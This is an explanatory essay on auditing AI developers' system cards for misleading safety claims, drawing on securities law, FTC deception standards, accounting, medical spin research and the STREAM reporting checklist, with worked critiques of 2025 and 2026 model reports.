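Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Rule 10b-5 already applied to Anthropic before the listing, because it also covers sales of shares in private companies. But now anyone can buy the shares, and what Anthropic publishes about safety can affect the price they pay. The rule covers statements made "in connection with" a purchase or sale of securities, and courts have read that phrase broadly enough that a system card could count if investors would be expected to rely on it. Section 11 applies to safety claims in the registration statement, with no need to prove intent, but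 not to a separate system card that Anthropic publishes next year. Anthropic will also have to file regular reports with the SEC, and a safety problem likely to delay an important model might be a known uncertainty that belongs in them.

On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is mostly a promise about the future, so if Anthropic broke it later, that wouldn't prove it was false when he made it. An investor would have a stronger case with evidence that the company didn't intend to keep the promise when he made it.

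But securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from those of users. An investor in a company with quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion might reasonably not care that a model refuses 71% of requests for scam messages in long conversations. The figure would become material to investors if it threatened a release or a large contract, or could lead to a costly lawsuit. It is material to the tutoring company either way. The interests of investors and users may have differed in this way for years at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

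### The net impression

Consumer law comes closer to the way most people read a system card. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choices or conduct. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled or that the seller intended to mislead, although it presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it.

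The FTC judges an ad by its net impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. Sellers are not responsible for every odd misreading, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

Under this test, accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable consumers may read only the headline. In a 2016 Federal Register notice, the FTC repeated that sellers must disclose qualifying information prominently and unambiguously enough to overcome the misleading impression. By contrast, the imagined investor in *Omnicare* reads each statement in light of the whole document.

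Suppose the developer prints the 98% in the card's opening summary and the 71% in a table 140 pages later. On the *Omnicare* approach, the table would count heavily against a finding that the card is misleading. On the FTC's approach, the summary could still mislead someone who reasonably stopped reading there. The FTC judges claims aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand them, so it judges prescription drug advertisements aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Considering the audience also seems the right way to choose between the two approaches here. A security researcher can be expected to find the table, but a head teacher choosing a tutoring product can't, so the summary should make sense without it.

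The FTC also presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. An auditor using this standard could therefore spend less time arguing that a refusal rate matters and more time showing what readers take it to mean.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a separate statement on AI, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It covers the answers that models give, rather than the documents that developers publish about them. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC would treat it as potentially deceptive for a company to steer a model away from correct answers in favour of another objective without telling users. Mistakes caused by a model's technical limits would not count.

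Public comments closed on 31 July. On 3 August, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would only explain how the agency intends to apply existing law. Auditors could still borrow the statement's idea that a disclosure should be more prominent the further the facts depart from what people would otherwise expect.

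### When following the rules is not enough

Accounting offers the most direct answer to a developer who says that its card followed every rule. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court in New York upheld the criminal convictions of three accountants who had audited Continental Vending, a vending machine maker. Continental had lent money to an affiliated company, Valley, which had lent about the same amount to Continental's president, Harold Roth. Roth couldn't repay Valley, so Valley couldn't repay Continental. A note in Continental's accounts disclosed the loan to Valley and that securities backed it. The note left out that Roth had ended up with the money and that most of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose value just when Continental needed them.

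Eight expert accountants testified that the note was generally consistent with accepted professional standards. But the trial judge told the jury that the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's finances and, if they didn't, whether the defendants had acted in good faith. The appeals court approved this instruction. Compliance with professional standards could be very persuasive evidence, but it wasn't conclusive. The court also noted that the experts relied on general professional judgement rather than a specific rule that settled the matter, so *Simon* is weaker authority for overriding a precise rule.

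A developer might similarly point out that all its competitors report refusal rates for single messages. That would be good evidence that it meant no harm, but it wouldn't show that readers formed an accurate impression.

Accounting rules now address this problem explicitly. IAS 1, the international standard on presenting accounts, requires a "fair presentation", which companies normally achieve by following the standards and adding information where necessary. In the extremely rare cases where following a requirement would be so misleading that it would defeat the purpose of the accounts, the company must depart from it, unless national rules forbid this. It must then explain what it did, why, and how this changed the figures. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires accounts to give a "true and fair view". If following the detailed rules isn't enough to give that view, directors must add information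 and, in special circumstances, depart from a rule that conflicts with it.

Suppose a future AI standard required developers to publish one refusal rate averaged over all their tests. A developer whose model refused 98% of 900 single messages and 71% of 100 longer conversations would report 95.3%. Readers would be almost as likely to miss the weakness in longer conversations as if they saw only the 98%. But the developer could print both rates beside the average and still comply, so it would have no reason to depart from the standard. SB 53 has no override like the one in IAS 1, but developers will rarely need one, because SB 53 sets only the minimum content and they can add to it.

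### Comparing the tests

| Test | Duty to speak | Role of intent | Whose understanding counts | What "material" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule 10b-5(b)** | Complete what you have chosen to say | Investors must prove a guilty state of mind | A reasonable investor | Substantial likelihood that the investor would consider the fact important |
| **Section 11** | Include what the rules require, and complete what you say | None needed for the company to be liable | A reasonable investor reading the whole document | Same as for Rule 10b-5(b) |
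| **FTC deception test** | Correct any misleading impression you create | None needed, but it can help to prove the case | A reasonable member of the intended audience, who may read only the headline | Likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct; presumed for safety claims |
| **Fair presentation; true and fair view** | Follow the standards, add what is missing and, rarely, depart from a rule | None needed for accounts to fall short; essential to the convictions in *Simon* | Investors, lenders and other users of the accounts | Under IAS 1, could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions |

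The tests that don't require intent are the best suited to deciding whether a card is misleading, because an auditor can apply them using the text and the facts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The accountants in *Simon* could appeal to a large body of written principles and long practice. AI developers have no settled standards for how long a test conversation should be, how to count a partial refusal, or how many attempts to allow. The lack of settled standards also weakens the *Omnicare* test, which relies partly on what readers know about an industry's customs. In AI, those customs can change from one generation of models to the next.

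The measurements are less stable too. Two accountants who check the same bank balance should get the same answer, but two teams measuring refusals on the same model may not, because they word the requests differently or use different graders. Company accounts also contain estimates, as the argument over the warrants shows, but accountants have established methods for making and disclosing them. A gap between a published score and an internal one is therefore weaker evidence of a misleading card than a gap between two bank balances would be of misleading accounts. If the internal figure were 95%, the difference from the published 98% might come from the test design. A fall to 71% is harder to explain that way, though the auditor should still check that both tests used the same version of the model and the same definition of a refusal.

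Securities law also has the advantage of a fairly clear reader with a fairly clear decision, such as whether to buy a share or how to vote on a merger. System cards have many readers, and a figure that is trivial to one may be decisive for another. The auditor therefore has to choose a reader and a decision. Before seeing the unpublished results, the auditor should write down that choice and how large a difference would count as material. Otherwise the auditor could too easily find a gap and then decide that it matters.

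## Listing what the card says and what it implies

After choosing a reader and a decision, the auditor can list the claims the developer makes in the card. This takes longer than it sounds because some of the most important claims are only implied.

### The claim inventory

A claim inventory lists every claim in the card, with its scope and the evidence it needs. The idea comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They want NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to require an inventory from anyone who submits a paper making safety claims about a frontier model. The researchers would fill it in themselves. An auditor has to do it on the developer's behalf, but similar columns work:

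- the claim, copied word for word, with its page number
- whether it is descriptive or a judgement
- its scope, including the version of the model
- the evidence someone would need to check it
- who outside the company may see that evidence

Exact copying matters because an auditor who paraphrases an entry might correct an error without noticing it. For example, in an illustrative inventory invented by Vishwarupe and colleagues, one entry says training reduced a refusal rate, although the figures show the rate rising by 23 percentage points.

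A descriptive claim reports a measurement, such as "scored X on test Y". A judgement draws a conclusion, such as "safe enough to release". Vishwarupe and colleagues count a claim as a judgement (they call it "normative") if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues for a deployment decision, says whether a model has crossed a threshold, or calls its safeguards adequate. If an auditor applied this rule to a whole system card, nearly every claim would count as a judgement, because the developer publishes the card to support a release. The rule works better if the auditor applies it to each sentence separately and links each judgement to the measurements behind it. For example, the invented developer's 98% refusal rate is descriptive. If the developer adds that the model is suitable for schools, that is a judgement, and the auditor should link it to the 98%. The auditor should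 also look more closely at any judgement that has no measurement to link to.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe five common types of safety claim. The examples below paraphrase theirs.

| Type | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness evaluation** | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public benchmark | Prompts, grading method, scoring rules, model version |
| **Alignment reduction** | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the reward model used to score outputs, the tests, the model before training |
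| **Red-team summary** | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, what the tests covered |
| **Controllability** | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version |
| **Risk-card summary** | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, assessors' qualifications, scoring criteria |

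OpenAI's claim that it followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex fits none of these types. The auditor needs another category for claims about the developer's conduct, for which the evidence is mostly company records.

The scope column should identify the system the developer tested, which might be the released model, an earlier saved copy, or a version with its refusals loosened for testing. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also record whether the test ran offline or in live use, which other components (such as monitoring) were running, and what remains uncertain.

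The auditor also has to establish exactly what each score measures. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces scores through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a particular subset and scoring rule. In its example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The paper also reports that, across about 100,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. An auditor should therefore expect gaps in this column and leave them blank rather than guess.

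### Who may see the evidence

The last column uses three disclosure tiers, which Vishwarupe and colleagues tie to how strong a claim may be.

- **Public (T1):** The developer releases enough for anyone to rerun the test, including the prompts, code and scoring rules. The claim can then carry full weight.
- **Controlled (T2):** Publishing the evidence would be dangerous, so the developer shows it to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publishes a summary. The claim can be strong but needs qualifications.
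- **Restricted (T3):** Nobody outside may see the evidence, even in confidence. The developer must explain why and weaken the claim.

Under this scheme, a developer can still mention a T3 result as background, but can't use it to support a claim that the model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that testing justifies its release. For example, if no outsider may review a developer's tests on biological weapons, the developer couldn't write, "Our tests show that the model is below our threshold for biological weapons." It would have to write something like, "We ran tests on biological weapons, but we cannot show them to anyone outside the company, so they should not be taken as evidence that the model is below our threshold."

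The weakening rule could most affect the claims that matter most. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a live test of whether a system can help with weapons of mass destruction, where the evidence may be too sensitive even for confidential review. They reply that other fields often review sensitive work confidentially. For instance, medical ethics boards review patient data, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone publishes them. This suggests that few claims should need T3. But confidential review requires qualified reviewers who are independent of the developer, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is small and overlaps with the AI companies.

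NeurIPS could reject a paper that broke the rule, but an auditor usually can't make a developer reword its card. The auditor can instead record each claim at the strength its evidence supports. A T3 claim may well be true, but outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

### An inventory for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful test case because its cybersecurity assessment mixes scores with judgements. The table shortens four of the card's claims, but a working inventory would quote them in full.

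| Claim | Kind | Scope | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model completed 80% of simulated network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Descriptive | Simulated networks; one success in 16 attempts is enough | Number of scenarios, result of every attempt, whether both models had the same tools |
| These results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy" | Judgement | The same simulated networks | Length of the successful runs, any human help |
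| There is no definitive evidence that the model is High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI treats it as High | Judgement | OpenAI's definition of High | What OpenAI would accept as definitive, results of all three sets of tests |
| The model has not shown long-range autonomy | Judgement | Proxy tests and expert opinion | A robust test of autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledged it lacked; the experts' reasons |

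The claims about autonomy are easier to compare in a table than in a long document. OpenAI thought the model had probably become better at working independently over long tasks, but not good enough to count as having long-range autonomy. Both claims can be true, so the auditor next needs to find out where OpenAI set the threshold for long-range autonomy and whether it did so before seeing the results.

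Irregular and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model themselves, so outsiders had some direct evidence of its cyber abilities. OpenAI's defence against the Midas Project depended on the internal experts' judgement about autonomy. If nobody outside could examine the reasons for that judgement, it would count only as background under the T3 rule.

### Finding the implied claims

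To find claims the card implies but never states, the auditor should first read only the summary, headings and charts, as a hurried reader would, then put the card away and write down what they would tell a colleague about the model. The auditor then checks whether the body and footnotes support each conclusion. The order matters because it's hard to recover a first impression after reading the full card.

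Medical researchers have long compared summaries with results, and they use the word "spin" for reporting that, intentionally or not, makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The abstract of a medical paper has much the same role as the summary of a system card. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite research showing that clinicians are 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than the full article. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found that 11 of the 87 articles it reviewed had a stronger conclusion in the abstract than in the full text.

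The common forms of spin also suggest what to look for in a card. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Some abstracts emphasised a significant secondary outcome (14%), a subgroup that did well (11%), or improvement within one group of patients when the trial was meant to compare groups (9%). An AI developer could emphasise an easier test or the language in which its model refused most reliably. It could also report that a new model is safer than its predecessor when the reader wants to know whether the new model is below a danger threshold.

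Comparing the summary with the body won't catch a slant that both share. In the same 93 reports, spin appeared in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the main texts.

For each implied claim, the auditor should record the words or chart that suggest it and the fact that, if stated, would stop readers from inferring it. Readers could infer at least three such claims from the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

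The 80% is the share of scenarios in which the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Its success rate per attempt could be anything from 5%, if every completed scenario had exactly one success, to 80%, if the model never failed in those scenarios. A reader who mistakes the 80% for the rate per attempt may think the model is more capable than it is, though this misreading doesn't flatter the model as spin usually would. The 80% is also the more useful number for someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

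The statement that OpenAI treats the model as High might lead readers to assume that every safeguard listed for High models was in place. OpenAI's note on its framework removes that implication, but only for people who read the note.

The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three sets of cyber tests, though readers might take the word "precaution" to mean that it is probably below High. Passing may be necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so the inventory includes the question of what evidence OpenAI would accept as definitive.

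Other auditors might read these passages differently. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, two reviewers used a standard form to look for spin, yet their average kappa was only 0.56, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two auditors should therefore list the implied claims separately before comparing notes, and treat the ones they disagree about as questions for readers.

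### Testing readers

An auditor can use a reader test to measure what people conclude from a card instead of guessing. The auditor randomly divides suitable readers into two groups. One group reads the card as published, and the other reads it with the withheld context added. Both groups then estimate the same quantities, and the difference between their average answers measures how far the card misleads.

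For the invented card, the question could be, "If a pupil chats with this model for an hour and makes 100 harmful requests, how many will it refuse?" Suppose people who read only the card answer 95 on average, while those who also see the result for longer conversations answer 74. Omitting that result has then made the card's readers 21 points too optimistic. Comparing the two groups is better than comparing the first group's answer with the true rate of 71%, because people may be too trusting or too suspicious of AI in general, and that bias affects both groups' answers.

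A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the card contains a half-truth, since new information can also correct a belief readers held before they opened the card. To help tell these cases apart, a third group can read the card without the 98% sentence. If they answer 80, the sentence moved readers 15 points further from the truth. If they also answer 95, it had little effect, and the missing figure looks more like a pure omission.

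The number of readers needed depends on how much their answers vary. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the auditor needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. To help judge materiality, the auditor should also ask readers what they would do, such as whether they would buy the product.

#### Evidence from paltering

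Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, provide some of the clearest evidence that true statements can mislead almost as effectively as lies. They asked 80 students to play the owner of a piece of land and negotiate face to face with a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial use. Each student asked whether the buyer planned a commercial development. The buyer always did, but gave one of three kinds of answer:

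| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: commercial use | 92% | $53.64 million |
| Palter: "We have only ever developed residential property before" | 8% | $46.46 million |
| Lie: residential use | 3% | $45.23 million |

The palter lowered the price by about $7.2 million compared with the truth. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant.

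Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before they learned the buyer's real plans. In a reader test, a misleading card may likewise score as well as a candid one if the auditor asks readers whether they trust the card, so it's better to ask what they believe about the model.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that people who check each sentence of a card for truth may feel honest and not notice that the card is misleading. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When the alternative to the truth was a palter (a true but misleading statement), 71% chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie offered a better chance of a sale. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie.

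One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her co-authors say she was not involved in collecting the data for either experiment, and the fourth doesn't know. Three say she was involved in a survey in which 52% of experienced negotiators admitted paltering in some or most negotiations, so that figure deserves more caution.

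The land experiment shows that paltering can work, but we can't use it to estimate how much a system card misleads, because the buyers were trained to deceive and the sellers had no document where they could check the answer.

#### Evidence from spin in medicine

Medical trials that test written summaries are a closer comparison to system cards. In a randomised trial published in 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues gave each of 300 clinicians an abstract about a cancer treatment that had shown no statistically significant benefit on its trial's main measure. Half read a published version with spin, and half read a version the researchers had rewritten without it. The researchers hid the treatments' names and kept the two versions within 25 words of each other in length.

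In one pair that Yun and colleagues reproduce, the original describes a treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten version describes it as "not more effective". The rewritten version also adds missing results, including death rates of 35.4% with the treatment and 33.5% with the comparator. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of slanted wording and missing facts, much like comparing a card with the same card plus the withheld context.

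Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They also rated the study 0.59 points less rigorous, which suggests they noticed a problem but did not fully discount the conclusion. The effect was small, and the estimate was imprecise even with 150 readers per version.

*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron) found larger effects in patients and caregivers than the 2014 trial found in experts. Spin in news stories raised patients' and caregivers' average ratings of a treatment's benefit by 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points in the three trials. The two studies used different texts, so they aren't a clean comparison between experts and the public. The larger effects are still a reason to recruit head teachers if the card's readers include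 them.

In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) tested spin and statistical significance together. They wrote four abstracts about two imaginary drugs for back pain and randomly assigned 404 people, mostly health students, to read one of them; 297 finished. All four reported the same advantage for one drug, 1.31 points on a disability scale. Two gave a p-value of 0.04, just inside the usual limit for statistical significance, and two gave 0.06, just outside it. Readers rated how strongly they agreed that the drug was better, from 1 to 7.

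| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| **Not significant (p = 0.06)** | 1 | 6 |
| **Significant (p = 0.04)** | 7 | 7 |

Without spin, moving the result across an arbitrary line changed the median response from complete disagreement to complete agreement, although the measured advantage was identical. Capability thresholds might affect readers of system cards similarly. A model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, but "below the threshold" sounds safe. An auditor can test this by giving some readers the score and its distance from the threshold.

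The trial also shows why the answer scale matters. The median rating from readers of the significant result without spin was already the highest possible, so spin could hardly raise it. An estimate from 0 to 100 leaves more room for differences to appear.

Reader tests are uncommon even in medicine. Only two of the 35 reports in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, examined how spin affected readers' interpretation. Nobody appears to have published a reader test for system cards. The GPT-5.3-Codex card would be a reasonable place to start. One group could read its cybersecurity assessment with the note on the framework and another without it, and both would then say which safeguards they thought OpenAI had in place. Since OpenAI did publish the note, this would test how much readers' understanding depends on finding it, rather than the effect of OpenAI hiding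 it.

### Using language models to compare summary and body

A language model can read a long card quickly and compare each statement in the summary with the passages behind it. The best evidence on how often models make mistakes at this kind of work comes from Yun and colleagues, who tested 22 models on the 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 trial. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%, but some models gave every abstract the same label. On a larger set of abstracts from other medical fields, the average was 60% and the best was 77%. That set is less reliable because another language model wrote the versions without spin.

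The models rated treatments 3.38 points more beneficial on average when they read the spun version, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Even models that were good at detecting spin were more affected by it than the clinicians were. Asking a model to look for spin before judging the treatment cut the average difference to 1.14 points. The spin also carried over into the plain summaries that the models wrote of the abstracts, so an auditor who asks a model to summarise a card may get a summary that repeats the developer's slant.

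The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and may well do better, but we can't tell from these results by how much. A system card is also far longer than an abstract.

Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a card has 300 pairs of statements to compare, six of which conflict, and a model judges 97% of pairs correctly, whether or not they conflict. It would probably find five or six of the conflicts, but it would also flag about nine pairs that agree. A person would have to check every flagged pair, which is manageable if the model quotes both passages and gives their page numbers.

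The auditor can plant mismatches between the summary and body in a copy of the card, such as a changed percentage or a deleted qualification, and count how many the model misses. If the model misses four of 20, its finding no mismatches in the real card is weak evidence that the summary and body agree.

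## Checking whether the published evidence supports each claim

Once the inventory links each judgement to the measurements behind it, the auditor has to decide whether those measurements support it. A developer might accurately report that its model scored 58% on a biology test, then conclude that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. To get from the score to the conclusion, a reader needs to know:

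- what the test measures, and what that has to do with the danger
- what score would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion
- who chose that score, and whether they chose it before seeing the results
- whether the result rules the danger out or only fails to show it

### Ruling danger out and failing to show it

The last point is easy to miss because both results sound reassuring. The difference depends largely on how hard the test is. Suppose a "capable" model is one that could give dangerous help, and that models pass two invented tests at these rates:

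| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 95% | 50% | 1.9 times as likely from a capable model | 10 times as likely from a model that isn't capable |
| **Hard** | 30% | 1% | 30 times as likely from a capable model | 1.4 times as likely from a model that isn't capable |

If a model fails an easy test of a dangerous ability, that is good evidence of safety, because a capable model would rarely fail it. Most capable models would fail a hard test, so failing one is only weak evidence. A developer that reports only the hard test can truthfully write that it found no evidence of the ability, even though it hasn't ruled the ability out. A model that passes the easy test isn't necessarily dangerous, but the developer needs some other reason to call it safe. All of this assumes that the tests drew out the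 model's full ability.

A developer that sets the danger threshold after seeing a score of 58% can choose 60% so that the model stays below it. Even if nobody does this deliberately, people under pressure to release a model may find a higher threshold easier to justify once they know the result. An auditor should therefore look for a dated document that sets the threshold, ideally one that someone outside the company received before the test.

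### The STREAM standard

The most detailed checklist for this kind of evidence is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria in six groups, though some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test.

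| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | 3 | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| **Construction and grading** | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; where the answer key came from. For human graders: who they were, how they graded, how far they agreed. For a model used as a grader: which model, how it graded, how its grades compared with others |
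| **Elicitation** | 3 | Exact version of the model; safeguards active during the test; prompts, tools and attempts used to draw out its ability |
| **Performance** | 3 | Main scores; margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| **Baseline** | 5 | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, their time and resources. Otherwise: why there is none, and another point of comparison |
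| **Interpretation** | 5 | Conclusions and the evidence for them; what would have changed them; expected progress in the next few months; time to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a full one. One criterion covers which scores would be meaningful. To meet the minimum, the developer must state whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. To meet the full requirement, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and state whether it set them before or after the test. A grader gives the report one point for meeting the full requirement, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and zero otherwise.

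McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Working in a laboratory is harder than choosing an answer, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has them, so the developer should test further.

The interpretation group matters most for tracing a safety claim. A developer has to describe what would have proved its conclusion wrong and, for full credit, say whether it had registered this publicly or with a credible outsider. In another invented example, a developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met, such as the model beating the average expert on two or more tests or improving novices' performance by at least 30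 percentage points. Readers could then check the rating themselves.

Developers following STREAM would summarise any notable disagreement about the risk and how they dealt with it. This criterion goes further than *Omnicare*, under which a company could leave out one junior lawyer's doubts.

STREAM only counts information in the model report itself. If the researchers who designed a test published expert scores in their paper, the developer gets no credit for those scores unless its report repeats them. Otherwise, every reader would have to find that paper and check that the developer used the same version of the test.

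A developer can get full marks on STREAM with a bad test, because STREAM grades how well the developer reports its testing, not how good the testing was. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. They hope that a well-reported bad test will at least look bad to an expert reader.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have been following it. Two researchers usually graded each test separately, then settled differences with a third. The companies had a chance to object.

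The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in the Claude 4 report was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. Developers could have done much better by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, at least one report earned at least a partial pass, and for eight of those, at least one earned a full pass. On one virology test, for example, only Google gave margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores.

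Google left out human expert scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test than the model did.

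None of the reports included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. The lack of a sample matters most for private tests. Anthropic used 33 private questions on biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these required planning or only recall. A test this short is also imprecise. A model that answered 24 of 33 questions correctly would score 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 85%. If the danger threshold were 80%, the developer could say that the model scored below it but couldn't rule out a true rate above it.

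Since these reports were unusually detailed, the results probably flatter the industry as it was in spring 2025.

### Strong results followed by a conclusion of safety

For *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman read reports from the same three companies and asked the simpler question of why the developers thought these results showed that their models were safe.

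OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its ceiling, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. But OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

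An auditor can make the gap visible by writing the argument out:

1. o3 matches or beats experts on three written biology tests.
2. *(Missing step)*
3. o3 can't yet give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

Perhaps OpenAI believed that novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on laboratory skills, which a written test can't measure. That would be a reasonable second step, but then the written tests couldn't rule the danger out, and readers would want evidence from a laboratory study. The auditor can suggest a missing step like this but shouldn't give the developer credit for it. The auditor should record the claim in the inventory as "unsupported" rather than "false".

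Google DeepMind based its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro on the claim that the model didn't "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. But it published only six multiple-choice results and didn't say how they related to those bottlenecks. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4. Since Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, being weaker than Opus 4 didn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

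The cybersecurity sections had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models didn't do well enough on professional hacking challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what score it would consider dangerous. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. This offered little reassurance, because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

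An auditor should also compare a report with the one before it. In reporting on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one set of biology tests valid for ruling out danger, because the scores were too close to the ceiling. Stein-Perlman found that in the Claude 4 report, Anthropic wrote that its new models were below the threshold on those tests but didn't mention its earlier doubts about them. Both statements could be true, but someone who read only the second report would give the tests more weight than Anthropic had a few months earlier.

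These examples don't show that the models were dangerous. Gemini's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that it wasn't, even without a stated threshold from Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the companies may have had good reasons for some of their choices, but readers couldn't check any reasons the companies hadn't published.

### What has improved in the 2026 cards

Developers now more often state that a model has crossed a danger threshold, which changes what they have to prove. OpenAI treats its best models as able to help novices with biological weapons, so it no longer has to show that they can't. It now has to show that its safeguards are good enough and that the models haven't reached the next threshold.

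Some 2026 cards also include the numbers that were missing in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a biology research model that OpenAI rates "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives an indicative threshold of 80% for High on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct answers, since safety training can hide what a model knows, and the score rose to 85.0%. With refusals counted this way, the model passed the thresholds on three of four tests. The published numbers let readers see that OpenAI's argument depends on how it counts refusals.

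OpenAI also lists a "multi-select" virology test for this model. This appears to be the harder format that had revealed o3's gain over o1.

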